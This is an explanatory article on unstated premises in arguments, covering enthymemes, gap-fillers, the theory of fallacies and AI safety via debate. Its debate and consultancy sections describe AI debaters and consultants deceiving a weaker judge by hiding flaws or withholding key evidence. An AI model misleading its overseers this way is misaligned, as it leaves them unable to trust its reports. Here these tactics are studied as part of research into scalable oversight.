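# Detecting unstated premises in AI debate and argument

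## What an unstated premise is, and how AI debate works

An argument gives reasons for a claim, but it often also relies on propositions it does not express. These are called *unstated premises*. Suppose a software team is deciding whether to release a program, and someone reports, "All 400 tests passed, so the program is safe to release." The test results support this conclusion only if the tests cover what can go wrong in use, which is the unstated premise. If they don't, the program may still fail even though it passed every test.

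Logicians and teachers of rhetoric have worried about unstated premises since Aristotle. AI safety researchers now have reason to worry about them too. One proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors is to have two of them argue in front of a judge, but the judge can wrongly accept an argument whose weak point is unstated.

### The vocabulary of argument

In logic, an argument is a set of propositions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* entry calls the reasons "premises" and the proposition they support the "conclusion". An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can be absurd. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Validity and Soundness* entry, the premises are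 that every toaster is golden and that everything golden can travel through time, and the conclusion is that every toaster can travel through time.

The release argument fails in the opposite way. Suppose that all 400 tests passed, but each simulated a single user, and the program loses data when two people save at the same moment. Then the stated premise is true and the conclusion is false. A valid argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion, as an open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective points out, so the release argument is invalid as it stands. Yet a listener who checks the stated premise, by asking for the log and counting the passes, will find nothing wrong with it.

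Now write the missing premise in, taking "safe to release" to mean that nothing will go wrong in use:

1. All 400 tests passed.
2. Anything that can go wrong in use would have made at least one of the 400 tests fail.
3. So the program is safe to release.

This version is valid but unsound, because line 2 is false. Rewriting the argument moved the flaw from the step between reason and conclusion, where readers easily miss it, to a stated premise that someone can examine and deny.

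Exposing a false unstated premise removes a reason for believing the conclusion, but it does not prove the conclusion false. Even if line 2 is false, the program may still be safe, because a lightly tested program can happen to work perfectly.

An argument of this kind is traditionally called an *enthymeme*, which now means an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. According to Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Aristotle used the word for an orator's argument from likelihoods or signs, which often left out a premise but did not have to. The Stoics defined the enthymeme by its incompleteness, and European textbooks followed them.

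### Why a premise goes unstated

Aristotle thought speakers leave premises out in consideration of their audience. To show that a man named Doreius has won a contest with a crown for its prize, he wrote, it is enough to say that Doreius has won at the Olympics, because every hearer knows that the Olympics award a crown and supplies that premise. Most omissions in daily life look like this one. People who spelled out everything they took for granted would be tiresome to listen to. Fewer than one in ten of the real arguments in Hitchcock's samples were logically complete.

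The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quoted in the conference paper *Enthymemes* (2006), includes this motive in its definition, which refers to propositions "thought too obvious or apparent to require explicit statement". This definition fits the case of Doreius, but it fits badly when the arguer never thought of the missing proposition or preferred not to mention it.

People who leave a premise unstated often never had it in mind. Hitchcock asks his readers to recall a recent piece of their own reasoning and check whether they were aware of omitting a premise. He expects that they were not. He adds that Aristotle's explanation could not cover such cases, since a person reasoning alone has no audience. An engineer who has only ever thought of the program as having one user at a time does not decide to skip the premise about coverage, because the question has not come up.

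In an experiment reported in *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024), participants who received only part of the information relevant to a decision assumed it was adequate and thought themselves as competent to decide as people who had more. Their decisions depended heavily on which part they had received, and they expected most other people to decide as they did. The experiment concerned missing information rather than missing premises, but the two are closely related, because someone who doesn't notice that a fact is missing won't notice that an argument depends on it.

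A *suppressed premise* is one that an arguer leaves out because stating it would weaken the argument. Lander University's logic text *Enthymemes* lists concealment as an occasional reason for omitting a premise. It quotes the logician John Neville Keynes, who wrote that fallacious arguments are seldom completely stated, "or their want of cogency would be more quickly recognised". It also gives the example "America is great because she is good". The conclusion follows only with the added premise "All good nations are great nations", which few people would accept once they saw it written down.

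The wording of an argument does not reveal why a premise was left out. A team whose members all know that the 400 tests came from three years of incident reports can say "all 400 tests passed, so the program is safe to release" without explaining where the tests came from. The same sentence could come from the engineer who never thought of two users, speaking in good faith, or from a contractor who deleted the failing tests last night. Since nearly everyone omits premises nearly all the time, an omission is almost no evidence of bad intent. A case for deceit needs something more, such as a sign that the arguer knew the premise was false or disputed. A premise omitted in good faith can still be false, as when a whole team shares a mistaken belief about its tests and so leaves it unstated.

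### Noticing, naming and checking

Dealing with an unstated premise takes three separate pieces of work, and a person can succeed at one and fail at the next.

Someone has to notice that a premise is missing. For the release argument, this means asking whether the program could pass all 400 tests and still be unsafe. A person in the habit of checking for such gaps can ask this without knowing the program, but someone who has seen well-tested programs fail will answer it much faster.

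Identifying the missing premise is harder than it looks because there is usually more than one candidate. The arguer may be assuming that the tests would catch every possible fault, or only that they would catch the serious ones, or that people will use the program in the conditions the tests imitate. A critic who picks the most extreme version will refute it easily, but the arguer may never have relied on it.

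To check whether the premise is true, somebody has to read the tests, find out how customers will use the program, and compare the two. Logic doesn't help with this. A manager may notice the jump from "passed" to "safe" and correctly name the assumption about coverage, but still be unable to tell whether it holds.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a problem with supervising AI systems. Developers train these systems partly on people's judgments of their answers, which fails when an answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to see. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to judge that objection either, and the objection may have flaws of its own. In a debate, the systems keep exchanging objections until they reach something the person can judge.

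Two equally capable AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. The debate is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by letting the other's mistakes pass. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters have more often assigned them opposing answers, one right and one wrong, so that they can score the judge's accuracy.

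Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as a claim to test by experiment. If it holds, a debater gains little by hiding a flaw, since an opponent with the same abilities can win by exposing it. Suppose one debater argues that the program is safe because all 400 tests passed. The other can expose the flaw in one sentence by pointing out that none of the tests has two people saving at once.

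Irving and colleagues put the idea in the notation of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Let *H* be a judge who answers yes or no to a question *q*. A system trained alone to satisfy the judge faces the condition

∃x H(q, x)

which means that some statement *x* gets a yes. Add an opponent and the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so that *x* must get a yes whatever reply *y* the opponent makes. The release argument may well satisfy the first condition. It fails the second if a reply about simultaneous users would change the judge's mind. With more rounds the formula grows longer, and Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to fast computation could in principle settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length. They call these results analogies only, and the proof assumes debaters who always find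 the best reply.

Irving and colleagues' first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, had to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were picked at random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when two programs took turns picking the pixels, one supporting the true digit and the other supporting a false digit that it had to name in advance.

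Neither program could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest one had to mislead the judge by choosing which true pixels to reveal, as in the release argument. The lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because the programs could reveal bright pixels but not black ones, so an honest program had no way to show darkness where an 8 would have a stroke. The lies succeeded mostly where the honest program could not point out that something was missing, though a game with digits is very different from an argument in natural language.

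### One adviser instead of two

To measure what the opponent contributes to a debate, researchers need a comparison without one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) devised *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is correct half the time, and the judge questions the expert before deciding. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers as its reward. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this method teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not its answers are true.

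Michael and colleagues used human experts who had read a science-fiction story and human judges who had not. The judges saw only the experts' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as verbatim. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, the difference disappeared (78% in debates and 80% in consultancies), perhaps because GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers and at attacking its opponent's. With newer debaters, debate seems to work better than consultancy again, at least for human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar technology and found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not. With weaker AI models as judges, the results were mixed.

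Consultancy is arguably too easy to beat, since an adviser who must defend a falsehood half of the time is worse than most real advisers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore drops the forced false advocacy, so its adviser's only handicap is the lack of a critic. Ordinary use of AI is similar. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who asks one model a question and must decide whether to accept the answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

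A weaker judge is badly placed to notice an omission. The judge can see a false statement on the page and doubt it, but has to think of a missing premise without any prompt from the text. The difficulty also depends on how the judge is weaker. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes judges who are less capable than the debaters from judges who only lack information that the debaters have. In the release argument, a capable judge without the test files could suspect a gap but be unable to check it, while a less capable judge could have all 400 files open and not see that anything was missing.

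A judge may know the relevant fact and still not think of it. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge choosing a holiday, who clearly prefers Bali to Alaska until a debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. In a debate, the opponent has a motive to bring up the passport, and the judge only has to decide whether the objection is sound. In a consultancy, the judge must think of the passport unprompted, and the consultant may prefer that it not come up. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies in which their judges chose wrongly, the judge never managed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

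## Deciding which premise is missing

Anyone who tries to supply a missing premise soon finds that many different propositions would fit. Logicians call a proposition a *gap-filler* if adding it to the stated premises makes the argument valid. Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, uses a stock example, "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal". Any of these would complete it:

1. If Elvis is a man, then Elvis is mortal.
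2. All men born in the twentieth century are mortal.
3. All men are mortal.

Line 1 is the argument's *associated conditional*, which joins the stated premises to the conclusion with "if" and "then". It makes a claim only about Elvis, so it would be false only if he were immortal. Line 2 needs a small additional premise, that Elvis was born in the twentieth century. Line 2 also makes a claim about billions of other men, and would be false if any of them were immortal. Line 3 extends the claim to all men, past and future.

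Logic alone doesn't determine which of these to add, since each makes the argument valid, but it does determine which is weakest. Let *P* stand for the stated premises, *C* for the conclusion and *G* for whatever the critic adds. *P* and *G* together entail *C* exactly when *G* alone entails "if *P* then *C*". Every gap-filler therefore entails this associated conditional, which makes the conditional the weakest. There is no similar limit on how strong *G* can be. "All animals are mortal" would do, given that men are animals. The conclusion itself would also do, as Govier (1987) points out in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, though an argument with its conclusion among its premises begs the question.

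This makes arguments hard to refute. Govier quotes a textbook by Stephen Thomas, who counts an argument as unsound only if every set of premises that would make it valid contains a falsehood. There are infinitely many such sets, so a critic can't refute them one at a time. The critic could refute them all at once by showing that the associated conditional is false, but on the usual logical reading it is false only when the argument's stated premises are true and its conclusion is false. In the Elvis example, the critic would have to show that Elvis is immortal. A critic who wants to show that the argument is bad without proving its conclusion false therefore has to choose a particular missing premise and defend that choice.

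The release argument has the same range of candidates:

1. If all 400 tests passed, the program is safe to release.
2. Any version of this program that passes these 400 tests is safe to release.
3. Any program that passes all its tests is safe to release.

A video game that passed its tests and then crashed on launch day refutes line 3, but the team could fairly reply that they never meant to make a claim about video games. To refute line 2, a critic must find a version of this program, say one from March, that passed the same tests and then lost customers' data. To refute line 1, the critic must show that the present version is unsafe, but whether it is safe is the question the argument was meant to settle.

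None of the three mentions what the tests cover. Another premise that fills the gap is that anything that can go wrong in use would have made at least one test fail. This premise is more useful because it gives a reason why passing should mean safety, and because a sceptic who reads it would know to look at the test files.

### Back-ups, and what the arguer had in mind

In a 1982 paper, the philosopher Robert Ennis separated gap-fillers from *back-ups*, which support a premise that the arguer has already stated. Burke's *Unstated Premises* (1985) illustrates both with a drinker who argues that a wine isn't Port because a Port would taste sweet. The back-up is that Port is a sweet wine, and the gap-filler is that the wine in the glass isn't sweet. In the release argument, "The log records every failure" is a back-up, because doubting it means doubting the stated premise that all 400 tests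 passed. Someone who trusts the log completely may still doubt the tests' coverage.

Ennis also distinguished the assumption an argument needs from the one its author used. *Enthymematic Arguments* (Hitchcock, 1985) gives an example where the two differ: "All socialists support trade unions, so you are a socialist." The speaker was presumably also assuming that you support trade unions, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because people who aren't socialists support unions too. On Hitchcock's account, the argument needs the much stronger premise that you have every property that only union supporters have, which hardly anyone would knowingly assert.

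Which of the two a critic should look for depends on the critic's purpose. To judge whether a conclusion follows, Hitchcock looks for the premise the argument needs, whether or not its author had it in mind. A historian who wants to know why Aristotle drew a conclusion looks for the premise Aristotle used, and can search his other writings for evidence. An engineer who trusts the 400 tests may have relied on the fact that they came from three years of incident reports. That explains the engineer's confidence, but it doesn't show that the program is safe, since the next incident may be of a new kind.

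According to Grennan, Ennis held that a needed assumption should be faithful to the argument, help to fill the gap, and be plausible. Much of the later disagreement is about what to do when these criteria conflict.

### Rival ways of choosing

W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Implicit Premises* gives students two rules. The added premise should narrow the gap between the stated premises and the conclusion, and it should not commit anyone to more than necessary. Taken strictly, the second rule always selects the associated conditional, "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion." Govier would ban that choice because checking the conditional is no easier than checking the original step.

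Hitchcock gives another reason to think the missing premise is stronger than a conditional linking the stated premise to the conclusion. He considers the argument "Depo-Provera is safe, because it is an effective contraceptive." This is a bad argument even if the drug is safe, and the natural objection is that the same reasoning would prove the Dalkon Shield safe, which was effective but unsafe. If the missing premise were only "if Depo-Provera is an effective contraceptive, then it is safe", the Dalkon Shield would be irrelevant. Since the objection is relevant, Hitchcock concludes that the argument relies on a general premise.

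To find the general premise, he first writes out the associated conditional. He then replaces any term that occurs more than once in it with a variable, and generalises as widely as plausibility and context allow. In the Elvis argument only "Elvis" repeats, so the conditional becomes "For any *x*, if *x* is a man, *x* is mortal", which is "All men are mortal".

Other cases take more judgment. In "Marijuana should be legal, because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal", the terms "marijuana", "alcohol" and "legal" all repeat. Generalising over "legal" would give the absurd principle that a substance should have every property of any substance at least as dangerous. Generalising over the other two gives a sensible principle about substances, but a critic who extended it to all activities could object that driving without a seat belt is no more dangerous than hang-gliding.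 Hitchcock thinks this objection is unfair and appeals to *charity*, the rule that ambiguous passages should be interpreted so that they make the best possible case.

The procedure generalises over "the program" in the release argument and gives "Any program that passes these 400 tests is safe to release". The context narrows this to versions of the team's own program, since the tests fit no other. This gives line 2 of the second list, but not the premise about coverage. Hitchcock noticed the same thing in Aristotle's example of Doreius, where the procedure supplies "Anyone who has won at the Olympics has won a contest with a crown for its prize". This could be true even if the Olympics gave no crown, provided that they admitted only people who had won one elsewhere. Aristotle's own candidate, that the Olympics award a crown, is stronger and is the obvious reason for believing the general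 claim. The premise about coverage is related to line 2 in the same way.

Govier objects that an arguer may never have accepted the generalisation. Her example is a 1970 passage in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin reasoned that since nobody would be shocked at sterilising a woman after her twentieth child, one could lower the number until the population stopped growing. A critic can supply the premise that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme but socially important one, and then refute it. Govier grants that this is easier than attacking Hardin's own step, but it is easier because the premise is so broad, which is also the reason to doubt that Hardin held it.

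Govier's rule, in a 1985 textbook that Hitchcock quotes, is that a critic must justify an added premise "with reference to the wording and context that is actually there". If the tester had written "these tests cover everything our customers do", the critic could point to that wording to justify adding a premise about coverage. Hitchcock complains that Govier doesn't specify how much wording or context is enough. He seems right, and her later chapter doesn't really supply a threshold. There she asks the critic to weigh the text, the arguer's known beliefs and a modest amount of charity, and warns against anyone who is confident that an argument "surely" has a particular missing premise.

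The charity has to be modest because a critic can easily replace a person's argument with a better one. Govier observes that if the aim is only to find out whether the conclusion is true, there is no clear reason to attend to the stated premises. The critic could investigate the program instead. Strong charity also hides what people think and threatens the idea of a fallacy. Suppose a manager believes that any tested program is safe. If a colleague reads this as a claim about these particular tests, the belief will go unchallenged and the manager will make the same argument at the next release.

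Gough and Tindale (1985), in *'Hidden' or 'Missing' Premises*, think the word "missing" causes much of the trouble because it invites critics to bring in material from outside. They prefer "hidden", and compare the critic to an archaeologist who digs up an argument rather than an architect who designs one. Their example is the argument that abortion is not murder because the soul enters the body with the first breath and the fetus is only a biological entity until then. The hidden premise is that only beings with souls can be victims of murder. The text strongly supports reading in a premise like this, but it supports "Killing a merely biological entity is never murder" almost as well, so the critic still has to choose. Govier similarly replies that people can dispute whether a premise is hidden in a text just as they can dispute whether it is missing.

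Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory, *pragma-dialectics*, treats an argument as part of a discussion in which people try to settle a difference of opinion. For an unexpressed premise, they distinguish a "logical minimum", which is the associated conditional, from a "pragmatic optimum", the most informative premise that the speaker's words and situation support. In their example "John is English; he is, therefore, brave", the logical minimum is "If John is English, he is brave", but a speaker who meant only that would add nothing to what the listener has already heard. The analyst therefore chooses "The English are brave", unless something in the conversation rules it out. In *Does the Traditional Treatment of Enthymemes Rest on a Mistake?*, Hitchcock (1998) doubted that such considerations give a coherent basis for this step, but he did not give his reasons there. One merit of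 the approach is that it suggests the listener could ask the speaker.

### The view that no premise is missing

Some philosophers, from Bernard Bolzano in 1837 to Gilbert Ryle and Stephen Toulmin in the 1950s, held that no premise is missing from "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal". The speaker has one premise and uses a rule to get from it to the conclusion. Ryle's example was "Today is Monday, so tomorrow is Tuesday". The sentence "If today is Monday, tomorrow is Tuesday" states the rule for drawing this conclusion, not further evidence for it.

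Toulmin called the rule a *warrant*, meaning a general licence to move from a reason to a claim. For example, we might claim that a man is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject, and the *backing* is whatever shows that this is true, such as the nationality laws. Grennan notes that Toulmin was inconsistent about the form of a warrant, writing it sometimes as a generalisation, sometimes as a conditional, and more often as a rule.

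One argument for this view is that people are usually unaware of having left a premise out. Hitchcock observes that people argue *from* their premises, so they should be aware of them, but only *in accordance with* their rules, which they can follow without being aware of them. Someone who reasons "It's in the car or the kitchen, and it isn't in the car, so it's in the kitchen" couldn't name the rule for "or", even afterwards. If "men are mortal" works as a rule, we would expect the speaker to be unaware of it.

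The view also avoids treating nearly everyone as a careless reasoner. Almost all real arguments fail the logician's test of completeness, and Hitchcock suspects that the test is at fault. A conclusion can follow because of what words mean, as "This is coloured" follows from "This is red". His later essay goes further, treating formal logic as a special case of a wider relation in which conclusions also follow by rules about drugs, contests or software. Such a rule must have no counterexamples, and it must also hold in cases that could have arisen but didn't. Suppose the team has released only one version, which happens never to have failed, so "Every version that passes these tests is safe" has no actual exceptions. The rule still fails Hitchcock's requirement if the programmers could easily have written a version that passed the tests and lost data.

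The classic support for rules is a comic dialogue of 1895 by the author of *Alice in Wonderland*. In it Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise accept the premises of a proof and refuse the conclusion. Carroll used a proof about a triangle, but Elvis will do:

- (A) All men are mortal.
- (B) Elvis is a man.
- (Z) Elvis is mortal.

In Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he must accept Z. Achilles offers him another premise, (C) "If A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise accepts C as well, and asks why he must then accept Z. So Achilles adds (D) "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true", and then (E), which adds D to the conditions. Each new premise is the associated conditional of the argument so far, and adding it creates a longer argument with its own associated conditional, so the process never ends.

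The regress proves that to infer anything, people must be willing at some point to act on a rule without listing it as a premise, but it doesn't prove that "All men are mortal" has to be one of those rules. Achilles could write that sentence down without starting the regress, which began only when he tried to write down the step from A and B to Z. Someone who thinks the Elvis argument lacks a premise can add "All men are mortal" and stop there, leaving only the rules of logic unwritten.

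Govier uses the regress to limit what counts as a missing premise. She excludes associated conditionals, truths about the meanings of words, and principles of method, such as the principle that unexamined cases probably resemble examined ones, but she accepts that some arguments do lack a premise. By this standard she faults Gough and Tindale, who analyse an argument comparing failed brakes to a failed mind and list "the two situations are comparable" as a hidden premise. Anyone who argues by analogy already assumes that the cases are comparable. A critic must still ask whether they are, but can do so without adding a premise.

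### Grennan's and Levi's doubts

Grennan accepts the generalisation but thinks logicians are wrong to treat it as a missing premise. He holds that a person who says "The stone was an emerald, so the stone was green" makes three claims: the premise, the conclusion, and an *inference claim* that if the first is true, so is the second. "All emeralds are green" entails the inference claim, but by itself it gives no reason to think that any particular stone is green. Grennan therefore classes it as a back-up for the inference claim, just as a gemmologist's report would be a back-up for the premise "The stone was an emerald". Since an argument isn't incomplete for leaving out such a report, he doesn't think leaving out the generalisation makes it incomplete either.

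The asymmetry is smaller than it looks. Hearing that the stone was an emerald also gives no reason to think it was green if the listener doesn't know what colour emeralds are. The new label doesn't save a critic much work either, since someone still has to find out whether emeralds are green. Grennan accepts that some arguments have unstated premises. "All emeralds are green, so the stone was green" leaves out the premise that the stone was an emerald.

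His other objection is harder to answer. Suppose everybody knows that 1% of emeralds are blue and the rest are green, and a speaker argues that a stone is green because it is an emerald. A logician who insists on validity will add the premise "All emeralds are green" and then reject the argument because that premise is false, even though the speaker never believed it. Grennan would instead assign a probability to the inference claim, 0.99 here, and multiply it by the probability of the premise. The product is the probability that the premise and conclusion are both true, so the conclusion alone may be more likely, but the product is still a better measure of the argument than a verdict of unsound. Software teams mostly argue this way, because they never expect perfection. If the tester meant "very probably safe", a critic who finds one rare fault outside the tests has refuted a premise that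 the tester didn't hold.

Levi (1995), in *The Case of the Missing Premise*, makes a broader attack, on the practice of rewriting arguments as lists of premises and conclusions. Take "Benny confessed to the crime, so Benny is guilty". Nobody believes the obvious generalisation, that anyone who confesses is guilty. "A person who confesses is likely to be guilty" is more plausible, but its truth depends on whether Benny confessed in a police state, or to a famous crime of the sort that attracts false confessions. The example has no speaker or setting, so a reader has no way to decide. Levi also thinks that Govier misread Hardin, whose remark about the twentieth child answered readers shocked by compulsory sterilisation. Hardin's case for the policy rested on other claims, including that voluntary measures would fail.

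Levi's main example is a letter to a newspaper advice column from Martha, a nurse who has assisted at 5,000 births. She opposes letting a three-year-old watch his mother give birth, because fathers in the delivery room so often faint. Levi tries to write her argument as a list and fails. "Family members do badly at births" is too broad, since Martha's experience probably comes from large hospitals that did little to welcome families. "Family members do badly at births in hospitals like mine" adds a qualification she never considered.

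A referee for the journal replied that Levi could reject these versions only if he knew what Martha's argument was, in which case an adequate version should be possible. Levi answered that this assumes an argument must fit into a list before anyone can understand it. Many years later, Govier called the proposal radical and noted that nobody seemed to have pursued it seriously. Levi's own analysis partly explains why. He says that Martha takes for granted that the birth will happen in a setting like the ones she knows, and he won't call this a premise because she never gave it any thought. But he had to put it into a sentence to criticise it, and someone looking for an unstated premise would have written the same sentence. His objection is still useful as a warning that an argument can depend on something that it would be misleading to say the arguer claimed.

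The procedure in *Why missing premises can be missed* (2020) departs less sharply from tradition. The analyst identifies an argument's type and derives a "lever" from that type, without adding a connecting premise to the text.

### "That premise is false" or "that does not follow"

Suppose again that the March version of the program passed the same 400 tests and lost data. Two critics can use this fact to refute the release argument, even if one thinks the argument has a missing premise and the other thinks it relies on a rule. The first will say, "You are assuming that any version that passes these tests is safe, and that's false." The second will say, "That doesn't follow. The March version passed them too."

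The tester can reply to the two objections in different ways. The first attributes a belief to the tester, who can answer "I never assumed that" and make a narrower claim instead, perhaps that any version written since the March fault is safe. The second only puts a parallel case beside the original. Levi describes a question of this kind, due to Michael Gilbert, for someone who wants to ban smoking because it is bad for you: "So then you'd ban alcohol as well?" The tester can still answer that March was different because the team has since rewritten the code for saving files. The tester and the objector are then arguing about which cases the rule covers, which is the old problem of how widely to generalise.

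Govier warns that if a critic always chooses the first objection, logic has nothing left to appraise. Every argument becomes valid once the critic has added enough premises, and the only remaining question is which premises are true. But a critic who says only "That doesn't follow" may leave the tester with no idea what to fix. Naming the coverage premise is more helpful here because the team then knows to look for faults that the tests would miss.

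Stating the premise matters more for someone deciding whether to accept an argument. A single parallel case is enough to show that a conclusion doesn't follow, but as Hitchcock says, failing to think of one may show only a lack of imagination. To establish that the conclusion does follow, somebody has to state the assumption and support it if necessary. A manager can justify blocking the release just by pointing to March, but signing it off requires the claim about coverage in writing and somebody to check it against the 400 tests.

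## Hidden premises in the theory of fallacies

In logic, a *fallacy* is a bad argument that many people mistake for a good one. *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* (Govier, 1987) adds two conditions. The person must be reasoning from one claim to another, so a false belief is not a fallacy, however popular. The mistake must also be of a kind that people make repeatedly. An argument can be a fallacy even if nobody intends to deceive.

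Many fallacies succeed because their weakest part is an unstated premise. This is a problem for logicians, because a critic who can add premises freely can turn any fallacy into a valid argument with a false premise. It is then unclear whether anyone made a mistake in reasoning.

### From Aristotle to Hamblin

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle called the enthymeme the orator's version of a *syllogism*, his word for a deduction. In the *Prior Analytics*, he based it on likelihoods, which are things that hold for the most part, and on signs, which vary in strength. A woman's milk is a conclusive sign that she has given birth, but fast breathing is only a weak sign of fever, since healthy people can breathe fast too.

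The Stoics defined the enthymeme as an incomplete argument, and their definition made its way into Aristotle's text. Some manuscripts of the *Prior Analytics* include the word "incomplete" in the definition, but modern editors usually delete it as a later addition. Scholars still disagree about what Aristotle meant, according to Walton (2014) in *Arguments with Missing Parts*.

By 1662 the newer meaning was standard. *Logic, or the Art of Thinking*, published that year by Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole and usually called the Port-Royal Logic, defines an enthymeme as a syllogism complete in the mind but incomplete in expression. One of its examples is a line from Ovid's lost play about Medea, in which she reminds a man that she was able to save him and asks whether he doubts that she can destroy him. The unstated premise is that whoever can save can also destroy, and spelling it out would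 ruin the line. On this definition the speaker already has the missing premise in mind, so a critic only has to discover what it is. The definition fits Medea's line, but it doesn't cover the many arguers who never thought of the premise they needed.

Aristotle listed thirteen kinds of fallacy in *On Sophistical Refutations*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives his example of one: a man in a fever is hot, so a man who is hot must be in a fever. Suppose a speaker says only "He is hot, so he has a fever." A listener could make the conclusion follow by adding the premise "Everyone who is hot has a fever", but that premise is false, since the man may be hot from running. The listener could instead add "Everyone with a fever is hot", which is true, but the conclusion still wouldn't follow.

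In his general account of fallacies in *Elements of Logic* (first published in 1826), Richard Whately observed that speakers usually suppress one premise, so the hearers of a fallacy must often supply either a premise that is false or one that doesn't prove the conclusion. He imagined a speaker who dwells on the distress of the country and infers that its government is tyrannical. The hearers can add "Every distressed country is under a tyranny", which is plainly false, or "Every country under a tyranny is distressed", which doesn't prove the conclusion even if it is true. Whately admitted that a critic's choice of which kind of fallacy to charge the speaker with is often arbitrary. He also thought that length helps to hide a fallacy, and that an argument too weak to fool a child in a few sentences could fool half the world when spread through a large book.

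The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin revived the subject with *Fallacies* (1970). He held that most writers since Aristotle had defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not. Hansen (2002) compared the definitions in logic books from Aristotle through Whately to the mid-twentieth century and found scarcely any support for Hamblin's claim. If fallacies are invalid by definition, a critic can eliminate them by adding premises that make every argument valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia's working definition, an argument that "seems to be better than it really is", allows a valid argument to be a fallacy.

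Hamblin also thought that modern writers had misunderstood Aristotle by forgetting that his fallacies belong to contests. In these contests, one person defends a thesis and another tries to refute it by asking questions and using the defender's answers as premises. A questioner who relies on an unstated premise is using something the defender never granted. Hamblin later designed formal dialogues in which each speaker has a public list of commitments, so that both sides can check what each has accepted.

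### What four fallacies leave unsaid

An argument *begs the question* if one of its premises is the conclusion, or if nobody would accept the premise without already accepting the conclusion. Whately's example was the argument that unlimited freedom of speech must benefit the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone have perfect liberty to express his sentiments. The premise is the conclusion in different words. *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) calls this the equivalence type and contrasts it with the dependency type, where the premise is a different proposition but its acceptability depends on the conclusion. Wilson opposed this division.

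A circular argument is harder to spot when the premise that completes the circle is unstated, which Fallacy Files' *Begging the Question* describes as common. Suppose a manager asks why 400 tests are enough to show that a program is safe, and the tester replies, "They cover everything that can go wrong." When the manager asks how anyone knows that, the tester says that the program has no other faults. Someone who doubted that the program was safe would doubt this too. The critic should ask the tester to state the premise about other faults plainly, and then to give a reason to believe it that doesn't assume the program is safe. A record of past incidents would be such a reason, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

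A single word can contain the disputed premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an argument that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering human beings. Murder is wrongful killing, so defenders of capital punishment deny that executions are murder. By using the word "murdering", the arguer assumes that executions are wrongful, which is the point at issue.

A *false dilemma* leaves out an option. Suppose a sales director says, "We can't afford to lose this customer, so we have to release the program today." The argument needs the premise that the team must either release today or lose the customer. The critic should ask for a slightly more general premise, that there is no other option. That premise is false here, because the team could release the program to ten users, or switch off shared editing until someone has tested it. Arnauld and Nicole called this mistake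 "imperfect enumeration", which the Stanford Encyclopedia explains as overlooking an alternative.

One additional option is enough to refute the premise that the options given are the only ones, but proving that premise is much harder unless the options cover every case by definition, as in "Either the test passed or it did not." A speaker can also introduce the premise by asking a question, which is why Eastern Illinois University's *Pragmatic Fallacies* classifies false dichotomy as a kind of trick question.

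*Equivocation* is a change in the meaning of a word partway through an argument. The standard example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is:

1. The end of life is death.
2. Happiness is the end of life.
3. So death is happiness.

"End" means a stopping point in line 1 and a purpose in line 2. A critic can expose the trick by holding the meaning fixed. If "end" means stopping point throughout, line 2 is false, and if it means purpose throughout, line 1 is false. Both lines are plausible only if the meaning changes, but then the conclusion doesn't follow.

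Words with both a technical and an everyday use are especially risky. An engineer reports that a program is "safe", meaning that it didn't crash in any test. The company's contract with a hospital permits it to install only "safe" software, meaning software that doesn't expose patients' records. A manager who combines the two statements will conclude that the contract permits the installation. We should ask for the premise that "safe" means the same in the report and the contract. This premise is about words rather than the program, so Govier probably wouldn't count it as a missing premise, but the manager's conclusion doesn't follow without it. Whately wrote an appendix on ambiguous terms that discusses thirty or more of them and runs to 50 pages, according to Hansen (2024), in *Notes to Fallacies*.

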